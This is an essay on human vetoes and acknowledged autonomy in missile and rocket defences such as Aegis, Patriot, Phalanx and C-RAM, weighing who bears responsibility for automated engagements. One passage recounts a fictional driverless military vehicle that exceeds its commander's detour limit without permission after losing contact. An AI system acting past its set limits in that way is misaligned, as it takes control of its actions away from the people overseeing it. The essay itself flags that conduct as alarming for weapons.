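# Nominal Human Veto or Openly Acknowledged Autonomy in Time-Critical Weapon Defences

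## The approval step, the automatic modes and the dispute over them

Time-critical weapon defences are guns and missile batteries that shoot down missiles, rockets, shells and drones in the last seconds or minutes before impact. Navies mount them on warships, and armies place them around bases and cities. At least 89 states operate air defence systems of some kind, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). Militaries automated these defences because attacking weapons became faster. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, the US Navy became much more worried about reaction time. By the end of the 1970s it had Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can find and fire at a target by itself.

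For about forty years, the computers in these weapons have been able to run a whole engagement. Governments still tend to describe the weapons as having a person who approves each shot or can stop it. The dispute is over whether that person's consent changes anything when only seconds remain, and what should follow if it does not.

### One missile, from radar to interceptor

Suppose an anti-ship missile comes over the horizon towards a destroyer. The crew has already made some of the human decisions by choosing an operating mode and loading the criteria that mark a contact as hostile. The radar picks up a reflection, and the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. Some tracks correspond to no real object. Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, points out in the paper *Trust in the Machine* that a turbulent atmosphere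 or a cluttered coastline can produce false contacts and hide real ones. An operator who suspects clutter can drop the track at this stage.

The next step is classification, in which the computer compares the track with stored profiles and sends an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A person can add information the radar lacks, such as an airline timetable, a reply to a radio call or a report from another ship. For the engagement decision that follows, the computer ranks the threats, assigns a weapon to the incoming missile and works out a firing solution. Either a person then decides to shoot, or the system follows a rule that people wrote earlier. A person may still be able to intervene after launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the operator of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can abort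 the interceptor in flight. Finally, the crew or the computer assesses whether the interceptor hit and whether to fire another.

Military writers call this chain the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. The most important part for the dispute is the decision window, the time between getting a usable track and the last moment an interceptor can be launched effectively. It may last minutes or only a few seconds. A person's knowledge helps most at classification, but the dispute is about control over the next step, the engagement decision. An operator who joins only at that step starts with whatever label the track already has.

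### Two controls and one word for both

Designers can give the operator one of two controls over an engagement. With an approval step, the weapon fires only if the operator consents. With an override, it fires unless the operator stops it in time. The two controls have different results when the operator does nothing because they are distracted, unsure or too late. Under an approval step, the interceptor stays in its launcher, leaving the ship in danger from the incoming missile. Under an override, the interceptor launches even if the computer has mistaken an airliner for a missile.

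The person's role is usually described by its position relative to a control loop. Montgomery, drawing largely on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, defines a person as "in the loop" when they actively participate in the task, "on the loop" when the machine acts alone but they watch and can interrupt, and "out of the loop" when the machine does everything without intervention. By these definitions, the approval step puts the person in the loop and the override puts the person on it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), by a former US deputy defense secretary, draws the same distinction and adds that US policy mandates neither arrangement, since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

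Writers use these terms inconsistently, though. Bode and Watts borrow a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking. At the next, they choose from a list that a program suggests. Below that, they approve a target that the program has selected, then have only a "time-restricted veto" over it, and at the lowest level they have no part. Bode and Watts label approval of the program's choice "on the loop", because the person is reacting to a machine's suggestion, while Montgomery and Work would call it "in the loop". But in their table of the engagement sequence, in the same report, Bode and Watts also put the operator who must approve weapons release in the loop. A reader who sees "human on the loop" in an official text therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the weapon will fire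 if the operator does nothing.

"Veto" has the same problem. It means the power to prevent a particular engagement, which a person can use either by refusing approval or by pressing the stop control in time. The time-restricted veto on Sharkey's scale is an override. The veto in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) is apparently also an override. Patriot operators in the Iraq war had ten seconds "to veto a computer solution" in what she calls a management-by-exception system.

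Much of the dispute depends on whether people mean the approval step or the override. The complaint that the human step delays the defence applies mainly to the approval step. An override adds no delay unless designers build in a pause for it, because the launch goes ahead on schedule when nobody objects. Someone who defends "the veto" may be defending only the override, and an opponent who wants to abolish "the veto" may be happy to keep the override.

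Bode and Watts argue that when a defence runs at machine speed, required approval can become a time-restricted veto in practice. They seem right about the quality of the decision, since an operator with three seconds to approve a shot cannot deliberate much. But the claim seems too strong, because a weapon that needs approval still does not fire if the operator freezes, whereas under a veto it would.

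### How crews set Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and C-RAM

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared its settings with Patriot's and found that the two work in very similar ways. The table follows their comparison for Aegis and Patriot, and Bode and Watts for Phalanx.

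| Setting | What the machine does | What the person does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, "Auto SM" doctrine | Identifies threats and alerts the crew | Orders each engagement | No launch |
| Aegis, "Auto-Special" doctrine | Engages every track that meets set parameters | Can halt an engagement | Launch |
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Identifies and ranks threats | Authorises each engagement | No launch |
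| Patriot, automatic mode | Engages every track that meets set parameters | Can halt an engagement | Launch |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Detects targets and fires within set parameters | Supervises and can abort | Launch |

Identification has its own manual and automatic settings. On both Aegis and Patriot, a crew can identify each track manually from its position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, or let the computer assign the identity. A crew may therefore order a shot manually based on an identity that no person has checked. "Manual" and "automatic" describe individual functions, so a single engagement can involve both.

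Aegis's automatic functions follow what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that an operator types into the system's command-and-decision computer. The conditions refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity and IFF reply, whether it is inbound, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. For example, a rule might tell the system to engage an air track if it is inbound, fast, low and inside a certain range, and returns no friendly reply. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the likely threats in the region and writes its statements to suit. It should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

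A captain who activates such an engagement rule under Auto-Special consents in advance to every shot that fits the conditions, without having seen any of the tracks. Whether that consent is wise depends on how well the conditions separate missiles from everything else in that stretch of sea, and on whether the crew understands how the rules work in combination. Drawing on interviews with Aegis operators, Montgomery reports that many do not fully understand how doctrine statements interact.

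That is one of her two explanations for why the US Navy does not normally use Aegis in this way. The other is the norm that a human, specifically the commanding officer, decides whether to use lethal force. The Navy has therefore deliberately put a human break between detection and engagement. Part of the break is in the doctrine statements, and part is hardware, a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that enables or disables the vertical launchers. With the switch set to inhibit, the software can still classify a track and compute a firing solution, but no missile leaves the ship. Montgomery concludes that the break turns a system built for a person on the loop into one with a person in the loop.

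Patriot's history went in the opposite direction. When the Army first fielded the system in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. By 2002 the Army's guidance had made automatic engagement the default, and for ballistic missiles the stated reason was the very limited time for a decision. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where little else flies, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes among aircraft and is much more likely to misclassify a target. The automatic mode is also close to all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where an operator can influence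 the engagement logic while it runs.

Crews can also improvise an approval step. In Iraq in 2003, commanders who wanted a second check before firing left their batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers in standby, so nothing could fire until someone ordered a launcher to "ready". That order therefore served as the approval to fire, even if the person who gave it did not remember this. The arrangement played a part in one of that year's shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

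Public descriptions of Phalanx appear to conflict over whether a human must approve each engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Aegis and Patriot among weapons that can engage without a human pulling the trigger on each shot. British military doctrine, quoted by Bode and Watts, describes Phalanx in automatic mode destroying incoming rockets with self-destructing rounds, within "very limited parameters". This is the task of C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), the land-based version that armies use to protect bases. But in 2014, answering a parliamentary question to the Ministry of Defence, Lord Astor of Hever named Phalanx as one of a few weapons for which people do not acquire the targets, and said that a human must still authorise weapons release. The statements are compatible if "authorise" can mean switching the automatic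 mode on, or if British crews refrain from using that mode. Lord Astor's wording is consistent with either explanation. The difference matters a good deal at a busy airbase because, as Work notes of Aegis and Patriot, a quick return to human control is especially important when friendly aircraft share the airspace.

### When a veto is only nominal

A veto is nominal if it exists on paper but the person who holds it lacks the time, the information or the authority to use it effectively.

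The test of time is whether a person can notice the track, make sense of it, decide and act before the decision window closes. A person who has enough time can still make the wrong decision. The captain of the USS Vincennes had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire on what proved to be an Iranian airliner.

It is harder to judge from outside whether operators have adequate information. Bode and Watts require operators to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. A display that only repeats the computer's classification fails the last requirement, because it gives operators nothing to check the classification against. According to CSET, in some of the 2003 Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode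 and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track.

The formal right to decide may belong to somebody who is not at the console. After the shootdowns in 2003, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley thinks this is impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to get that authorisation. Even an operator who has the right to refuse may have learned never to use it. CSET quotes a description of Patriot crews as biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

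The results of these tests depend more on the situation than on the weapon. The same crew at the same console may have a real veto over one slow aircraft but only a nominal one over a salvo of missiles. This makes a general assurance that "a human is in control" hard to assess. In Hawley's experience, the US requirement for "positive human control" can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". Even people who have time, information and authority may approve a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for contrary evidence.

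### The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone

A nominal veto can also affect how responsible people feel and whom others blame. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, wrote about the moral buffer in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and developed the idea two years later. A moral buffer is the distance that an artefact or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, puts between its user and the harm done, which makes the user feel less responsible. Cummings separates this from what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which people switch off their self-censure so as to do something reprehensible, though the buffer can make disengagement easier. She also suggests that people may treat the computer as another member of the team and unload responsibility onto it as they do onto colleagues.

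She argues mostly by analogy. She reports that in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 70 per cent of subjects refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, but only 35 per cent refused when that person was out of sight. Her military examples are cruise missiles and armed drones aimed at people far away. The idea fits missile defence less well, because the intended target usually has nobody aboard. The buffer matters there mainly when the track may be an aircraft, since the symbol on the screen looks much the same for an aircraft as for a missile.

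The other term, "moral crumple zone", comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. It means a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand amid many alerts, stalled the aircraft. In Elish's reading, blame centred on the pilots, although automation had shaped the emergency and left them little practice in handling it.

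The buffer concerns what operators feel before and during an engagement, and the crumple zone concerns what others do to them afterwards. Both can affect the same person. An operator who has three seconds to decide whether to press a button might feel hardly responsible for the shot and still be the obvious person to punish for it.

### The two positions

One side holds that where the human step cannot change the outcome, armed forces should remove it and say so. It favours acknowledged autonomy, in which officials state openly that the weapon selects and engages targets once activated, and name who answers for the results. Those people would be the designers, the commanders who switch the weapon on, and the people who write the rules of engagement, which state when, against what and under whose authority force may be used. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*,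 a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, expresses part of this view, calling a human whose sole function is to approve a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure". Montgomery likewise argues that the person in the loop should not, and cannot, serve as the backstop for doubts about the machine.

The other side would keep a human veto even where it is weak. Its supporters argue that the veto adds friction to the use of force, supports deterrence and helps keep defensive fire legitimate to the public and other states. Bode and Watts share this side's premise that control at the point of use is decisive and that earlier control, such as during research and development, cannot replace it. But they object to a token veto, and want international law to require the understanding and capacity for scrutiny that a real veto needs.

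## The case for dropping the approval step and naming who is responsible

The argument for acknowledged autonomy has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In a time-critical engagement, the approval step cannot change the outcome.
2. When an engagement goes wrong, the step moves the blame to the operator.
3. It thereby relieves designers and commanders of scrutiny.
4. Armed forces should therefore drop the step, and assign responsibility before anyone activates the weapon.

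This argument combines ideas from human-factors engineering, military law and the study of government algorithms. Some of the people who developed those ideas would not accept its conclusion.

### Whether approval can change the outcome

The first premise rests on the limits of human reaction time. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, writes that even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. She says militaries let defensive systems authorise launches themselves because of this "neuromuscular lag".

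A half-second reaction time settles little by itself, since the ten seconds that Patriot operators had in Iraq would allow twenty such reactions. Checking whether the computer has identified the track correctly takes much longer. *The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), quotes a former C-RAM operator as saying that the operator "just presses the button that gives the authorization to the weapon", and that such limited involvement "starts to reach the limits" of what people can react to in the time. This is one person's recollection, and it stops short of saying that people cannot react in time.

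The premise is also ambiguous. If the operator approves every shot in time, the step is useless but does the defence no harm. If the operator is sometimes late, the step changes the outcome, because a mortar round that the gun could have hit lands. The argument for dropping approval to protect the people on the base depends on the second case, and it would be stronger if it claimed that approval cannot improve the outcome and sometimes makes it worse.

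That claim is plausible for a mortar round seconds from impact. It is much less plausible for a helicopter minutes away that the radar has mislabelled, because the battery's crew could call the control tower. So the claim supports dropping approval for some kinds of target but not others, and a battery that may face both would need a different rule for each.

### Where the blame goes

The second premise applies Elish's moral crumple zone to the person at the console. DiNapoli's main example is the collision of 21 August 2017, when the US destroyer John S. McCain ran into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait and ten sailors died. In its first investigation, the Navy blamed the accident mainly on the crew's "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It later charged the captain with homicide and charged a chief petty officer, who was responsible for training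 on the navigation system, with dereliction of duty.

The National Transportation Safety Board also investigated and found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship was sailing in a backup mode that let other stations take over the steering unilaterally. Control passed inadvertently from the helm to one of them, and the crew became confused about who had it. A later Navy investigation acknowledged that designers tend to add automation to save money without considering operators who trained on older equipment. Yet according to a 2019 press report that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

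The case supports the premise only in part. The McCain's sailors were steering the ship, so they had far more influence on events than an operator who presses a button when a light comes on. The accident does illustrate that investigators may concentrate on the people present even when the design contributed. But this can happen without an approval step. An operator who supervised an automatic mode, or had switched it on an hour earlier, would also have been present, so dropping the approval button might not protect them.

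The premise is stronger as a claim about fairness. Devitt (2023) writes in *Meaningful Human Command* that, by the usual philosophical conditions, people are morally responsible only if they are free to decide, know the circumstances and can act on their decision. An operator with a nominal veto fails at least one of these conditions. Devitt calls soldiers in this position "cooked apples", as distinct from "bad apples", who know how they should behave and deliberately do otherwise. On this account, punishing a cooked apple is unjust, even if approval is formally part of the operator's job.

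### Who escapes scrutiny

The most developed version of the third premise comes from outside the military. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. One is a Washington State law that lets agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Another is the European Union's restriction on significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

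Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do so. Second, and as a result, having a person formally in charge makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and creates a false sense of security, while vendors and agencies shift accountability for its errors to low-level staff.

The same mechanism could operate at a missile battery. A minister who can tell parliament that a human authorises every shot has less reason to explain how often the radar mislabels aircraft. But Green's evidence concerns judges, social workers and other officials, who make decisions about individual people and usually have much more time than a gun crew. Having less time makes the crew's task harder. However, much of the worry about government algorithms is that they apply rigid rules to people and make biased predictions about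 them, and neither concern applies when the target is a mortar round. The closest military parallel is a computer misidentifying an aircraft with people aboard as a threat.

The premise also groups designers with commanders, although the McCain's captain fared much worse than its designers. A commander at the scene may be nearly as exposed to blame as the operator. The people most likely to benefit from the operator's presence are those furthest from the console, such as the manufacturer, the officials who accepted the test results, and the senior officers who chose where to put the weapon.

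Green rejects the idea that governments should respond by abandoning human oversight and relying on the algorithm's judgement. He instead proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. Then the public must be able to review the justification, and the agency must receive approval before it uses the algorithm. This is stricter than acknowledged autonomy, because an agency that cannot show its overseers are effective would have to keep the algorithm out of the decision and could not just drop the overseers. For a base under rocket fire, that could mean switching the guns off, which few people on either side of the weapons dispute would want.

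### Naming people and dropping the step are separate decisions

The argument's conclusion is that armed forces should drop the approval step and name who is responsible, but the premises do not support both parts equally. If operators take the blame while designers escape scrutiny, there is good reason to name the people who answer for the design, the engagement rule and the activation. An armed force could do that and still keep its approval step. The case against the step depends mostly on the first premise, along with a weaker hope that operators who no longer approve engagements will be harder to scapegoat. People who value even a weak veto for its friction and legitimacy can therefore accept most of the proposals for assigning responsibility earlier.

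Those proposals have to explain how a person can be responsible for a shot they did not approve. DiNapoli begins by discarding the term "loop", partly because nobody can say where a loop begins and ends. If a driver's loop includes the decision to set adaptive cruise control, the driver is in it, but if it covers only the car's speed and distance, the driver is on it. In the same way, a C-RAM crew in automatic mode is outside the loop of a single shot, while the officer who switched the gun on is inside the loop of that night's defence. DiNapoli also objects that the term sets no minimum for what the person does, so even an operator asleep at the controls counts as in the loop. He adds that it draws attention away from design and testing, and that it describes people by their position around a machine when the machine should be subordinate to them.

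Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, reaches a similar view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He says that its drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop", and he suggests that officials stop using it. He prefers to speak of human responsibility for the use of force. When Phalanx is in automatic mode, he finds human judgement in the commander's decision to authorise its use to protect the ship and in an operator's decision to switch it to automatic.

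This account makes clear who decides, but it may only move the problem to an earlier decision. Horowitz says the operator switches to automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. That decision could be as rushed as approving a single shot, and the person who makes it could become the new crumple zone. Assigning responsibility "before activation" is an improvement only if that person has time to think.

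Horowitz also mentions an exemption that works against acknowledged autonomy. The directive requires two additional senior reviews for some autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. Systems that defend bases and ships are exempt because, in his view, the existing processes are sufficient. The usual testing rules still apply, but these systems can be developed and fielded without the additional reviews, which are an obvious occasion for an identifiable official to accept responsibility for a design.

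DiNapoli keeps the phrase "meaningful human control" but redefines it. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. Earlier definitions commonly require that someone always be able to intervene, but he rejects this requirement because he considers it too narrow and contrary to what states already do. He says his arguments apply equally to missile defence.

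DiNapoli uses C-RAM to show both that an operator can become a rubber stamp and that people can control a fully autonomous weapon through its design. These uses are compatible if the engineers really hold the control. DiNapoli quotes another writer's claim that humans "truly make the targeting decision" when the gun applies rules that software engineers wrote. If so, the engineers should answer for the decision much as a gunner would. DiNapoli believes that once a state has ensured meaningful control, accountability "naturally flows" to those who exercised it. His own example of the McCain counts against this, because the designers shaped the steering system but the crew bore the consequences.

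### Certification in place of control

Cummings would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". She considers the idea of control ill-defined and possibly a distraction, because a pilot or operator who is stressed, short of time and poorly informed is badly placed to exercise it. She thinks the most meaningful decision is the earlier one about which targets to attack and under what conditions.

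She divides certification into two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate under the law of armed conflict and states the conditions under which it stays legitimate. In the design layer, rigorous testing has to show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than a human would in similar circumstances, and that it resists hacking. Both the manufacturer and the military branch that buys the weapon would have to certify it to international standards, which did not exist when she wrote.

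Cummings's example of a failure in the strategic layer is NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. The coordinates came from the Central Intelligence Agency, which had used faulty maps, and the review process missed the error. Three journalists died. Cummings observes that the line of accountability for such a mistake is quite clear, because people chose the target in advance and others approved it. That clarity did not prevent the mistake, but it made it possible to find out who was responsible.

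Cummings writes mainly about offensive weapons, and her scheme needs some adapting for defence. Nobody picks out an incoming rocket days beforehand, so the nearest equivalent to her strategic layer is the engagement rule, which certifies a whole class of targets in advance. Her best example for the design layer, a Tomahawk cruise missile flying to a building on a map, is also a much easier case than an unknown track in crowded airspace. And the standard of "better than a human" needs two measurements in a defensive weapon, because a gun could hit more rockets than a crew would but also fire at more friendly aircraft. Someone has to decide how to weigh the two, and the certificate should record who did.

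### Two versions of "meaningful human command"

Devitt models her version of advance responsibility on advance care directives, which since the 1970s have let patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. She proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons. Before an operation, a commander would work through possible engagements with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using a simulation that slows events down enough to follow. The commander would then sign a document that sets out what the system may do and who is responsible for which parts of its behaviour.

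The value of the signature depends on how the commander came to give it. Devitt argues that someone who received only partial information, chosen to suit another person's agenda, has not acted freely enough to be morally responsible. She applies the standard doctors use for a patient's consent, and warns against letting decisions become box-ticking. She argues that where the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should record the justification, but she does not recommend any particular weapon.

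Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. A good deal of evidence indicates that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients cannot foresee the choices that will arise. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a small set of functions and will not change its mind. Her reply is more convincing for a gun that shoots at mortar rounds than for a robot that roams a battlefield. The cases also differ in that a patient consents to risks to his or her own body, while a battery commander also accepts risks on behalf of aircrews and anyone living under the line of fire.

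*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, April 2026) uses the same name for a different idea. It starts from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent and use its initiative within certified limits. In the paper's fictional example, a driverless vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has ordered it to report back before any detour that adds more than five per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a seven per cent detour, the vehicle's message does not get through, and it goes ahead without permission. The commander approves the detour when the news arrives.

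This is a success in the story, but it would be alarming in a missile defence, because a gun would widen its own engagement limits when it lost contact with headquarters. Devitt's fixed directive suits a C-RAM battery better, since the battery's limits are not meant to change. Devitt also wants to bind actions to specific people, while Hepworth and colleagues speak of ensuring accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit". Unit-level accountability may accurately describe how armies work, but it gives an inquiry no particular person to question.

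### What open responsibility would require at one battery

For a C-RAM battery guarding an airbase where friendly helicopters come and go, openly dropping the approval step would first require a written engagement rule. The rule might allow the gun to fire without approval at any track whose trajectory matches that of a rocket, shell or mortar round and will end inside the base. The commander responsible for the base's defence and airspace would sign it. The rule would exclude drones, which are easier to confuse with light aircraft, so the crew would still have to approve firing at them.

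The rule would need to limit area and time as well as target type. The area would include the sectors of sky where the gun may fire and the ground beneath, where fragments could fall. The time limit might be twelve hours, or less if helicopter traffic changed. With a short limit, somebody would have to reconsider the rule before it stopped matching conditions at the base.

A named officer, who need not be the person who signed the rule, would activate the automatic mode. The officer should be able to refuse, because otherwise their sign-off would be a formality, like the veto it replaces. To have a real choice, the officer would need to see the flight schedule, the radar's known faults and the test results, preferably before any rockets are fired that night.

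The test evidence should cover conditions like those at this base, including helicopters on their normal approaches. One useful test would be to replay recorded tracks to both the automatic mode and a trained crew with an approval step, and count for each the rounds that got through and the aircraft the gun would have fired at. The manufacturer would sign for the accuracy of the results and a defence official for accepting them. This follows Devitt's list of contents for a directive, which separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised. Her list also includes records for a review after the action. The battery's logs would preserve the raw radar data, the identity the computer assigned, the version of the rule in force, and the time of every mode change. Someone other than the battery or the manufacturer should hold them.

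A supervisor would keep a switch to stop the gun. They may use it too late to prevent the first bad engagement, but they can still prevent a second. DiNapoli compares this kind of control to making popcorn in a microwave, where nobody controls the individual kernels but a person can turn the oven off when the popcorn starts to burn.

If the gun nevertheless fires at a helicopter, the battery's inquiry can examine whether the order, the sensor or the training was at fault. DiNapoli shows that responsibility depends on this in a similar case, in which a drone attacks the wrong man because of the colour of his hat.

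| What the inquiry finds | Who answers first |
|---|---|
| The helicopter's track fitted the signed rule | The commander who signed the rule |
| The computer misread the track in conditions that the tests were supposed to cover | The manufacturer, and the official who accepted the tests |
| The battery was operating outside its limits of area or time | The activating officer |
| The testers knew of the fault, but no warning reached the battery | The officials responsible for training and technical warnings |
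| The supervisor had time and good reason to stop the gun, and did not | The supervisor |

Under this scheme, the operator can still be at fault, but only for something he or she could have done. The inquiry would need the power to obtain the company's software and test records and to question its engineers. Without that power, it could establish the facts in the first, third and fifth rows fairly easily but would struggle with the others, so blame would shift back to the people on the base.

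### The risk that nobody answers

A critic may reply that the scheme removes the one person who reliably answers for mistakes without replacing them. Cummings writes that the United States indemnifies manufacturers of military weapons against battlefield accidents. She wants this policy to end, especially for autonomous weapons. While it lasts, naming the manufacturer may have little practical effect, because the company can be responsible on paper and lose nothing.

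Ending the indemnity would give manufacturers a stronger reason to test for rare errors and disclose the ones they find. But Cummings's proposal puts the burden of proof on both the manufacturer and the military without explaining how to divide it. This would be a problem if a company built exactly what the military ordered and the military then used it in a place nobody had designed it for. Devitt describes a simpler rule that Australia was considering for self-driving cars, under which the company is liable while its software drives and the human is liable after taking over. She cautions that war differs from traffic because states must be able to trace the use of force to particular people. The rule would also be hard to apply at a battery where a commander wrote the engagement rule and the company wrote the software that follows it.

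The other half of the objection is that command is spread across many people. In 1994 two US fighter aircraft shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another, who was talking to the fighters, did not know. Cummings reports that one government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. With so many causes, each person can truthfully say that the outcome depended on somebody else. Naming five responsible officials could leave each of them with the same defence.

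As a partial remedy, Devitt suggests requiring a higher commander to understand the directive for each autonomous system under his or her command and to accept ultimate responsibility for its use. That would at least stop the listed parties from passing responsibility to one another. It would not hold the manufacturer responsible, though, and a commander who accepts responsibility for everything may become another crumple zone, blamed for failures he or she could do little to prevent.

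The objection shows why it is safer to set up the new lines of responsibility before dropping the approval step. If a government drops the step first and promises to deal with indemnity, logs and powers of inquiry later, there may be a long period in which nobody is accountable. But the objection does not justify keeping the operator as a scapegoat, because punishing someone who could not have changed the result gives nobody a reason to fix the radar.

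### Certifying a system that learns

Certification also has to work, and Cummings herself wrote in 2019 that engineers had not solved this problem for systems that rely on machine learning, whether military or civilian. They did not know how to test such systems for all possible errors or predict their behaviour in unforeseen conditions. She gave the example of a vision program that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in normal poses but failed when they lay at odd angles. Those examples are dated and are weak evidence of how often a current vision system would fail.

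In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues still wrote that it may not be possible to predict a machine's actions in every circumstance, and they proposed constraining its decisions instead. DiNapoli is more optimistic. He argues that people can understand a system through extensive testing even if they cannot explain its inner workings, much as Kepler described the motion of the planets decades before Newton explained it.

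The comparison with astronomy leaves out the enemy, who can learn how a classifier works and build something to fool it. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The confidence figure describes how well the image fits the model, not whether a truck is there. A certificate based on last year's rockets may therefore be a poor guide to how the system will handle new decoys.

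This is less of a problem for many weapons already in service. Cummings classes Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome as primarily automated systems, meaning that they follow clear, repeatable rules. Testers can check such rules against known conditions, although, as Montgomery found with Aegis, the people who use them may not understand how they interact. So the scheme for the C-RAM battery is easier to defend if its software applies fixed criteria to a trajectory. If a later version used a learned classifier, every retraining could change which tracks the gun fires at, so the old test evidence and signatures should lapse with each update.

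An approval step would not make up for missing certification, because a hurried operator is unlikely to catch an error that months of testing did not reveal. If testers cannot show how a learned classifier behaves among friendly aircraft, it is more honest to restrict it to airspace where no aircraft fly, or to let it advise the crew only on tracks that leave time for a person to check.

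## The case for keeping even a weak veto

Defenders of the veto can accept that a hurried operator seldom catches what months of testing missed. They would still keep the operator for reasons that depend less on the quality of each decision. They cite friction, deterrence, legitimacy and the precedent that openly automatic defences would set for other weapons.

### What a person at the console could be for

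In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who require a human in an automated process rarely say what that person should do. The paper lists nine possible roles, several of which are unrelated to making the system more accurate. Many of its examples are civilian, so the last column of the table gives a counterpart at a missile battery.

| Role | What the person is there to do | At a missile battery |
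|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases the rule does not fit | Refuse to fire at a mislabelled airliner |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Stop a gun that is firing at false contacts |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain to an inquiry why the battery fired |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | Decide whether to shoot at an enemy pilot |
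| Accountability | Answer for the result | Face a court martial |
| Stand-in | Prove that somebody has done something about the risks | Let a minister say that a human is present |
| Friction | Slow the system, or slow its adoption | Limit the rate of fire and the number of batteries |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keep the operator's post in the budget |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Pass information between the computer and headquarters |

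Only some of these roles, such as the corrective one, require good judgement within the decision window. People add friction simply by being slower than computers, and a stand-in only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in automated processes are stand-ins. Hawley's "warm body" at the control station is also a stand-in, although Crootof and colleagues use that phrase for people who are there to protect their jobs. Few people would defend a weak veto on the grounds that it lets a minister reassure parliament. Friction is a more serious defence, since it could work even if the operator approved every shot.

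### Friction

An approval step limits how fast a weapon can fire, because someone has to consent each time. Crootof and colleagues compare it with the online tests that visitors must pass to prove they are not robots, and with the idea of curbing high-frequency trading by having people approve each trade.

The limit on the speed of attack holds even when people approve targets without thinking. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, discuss AI targeting systems of the kind developed under the US military's Project Maven, where a person may have to authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Schwarz and Renic, who oppose autonomous weapons, take this as a sign that approval has become mechanical. They are probably right, but such a system still attacks no faster than the person can press "Accept".

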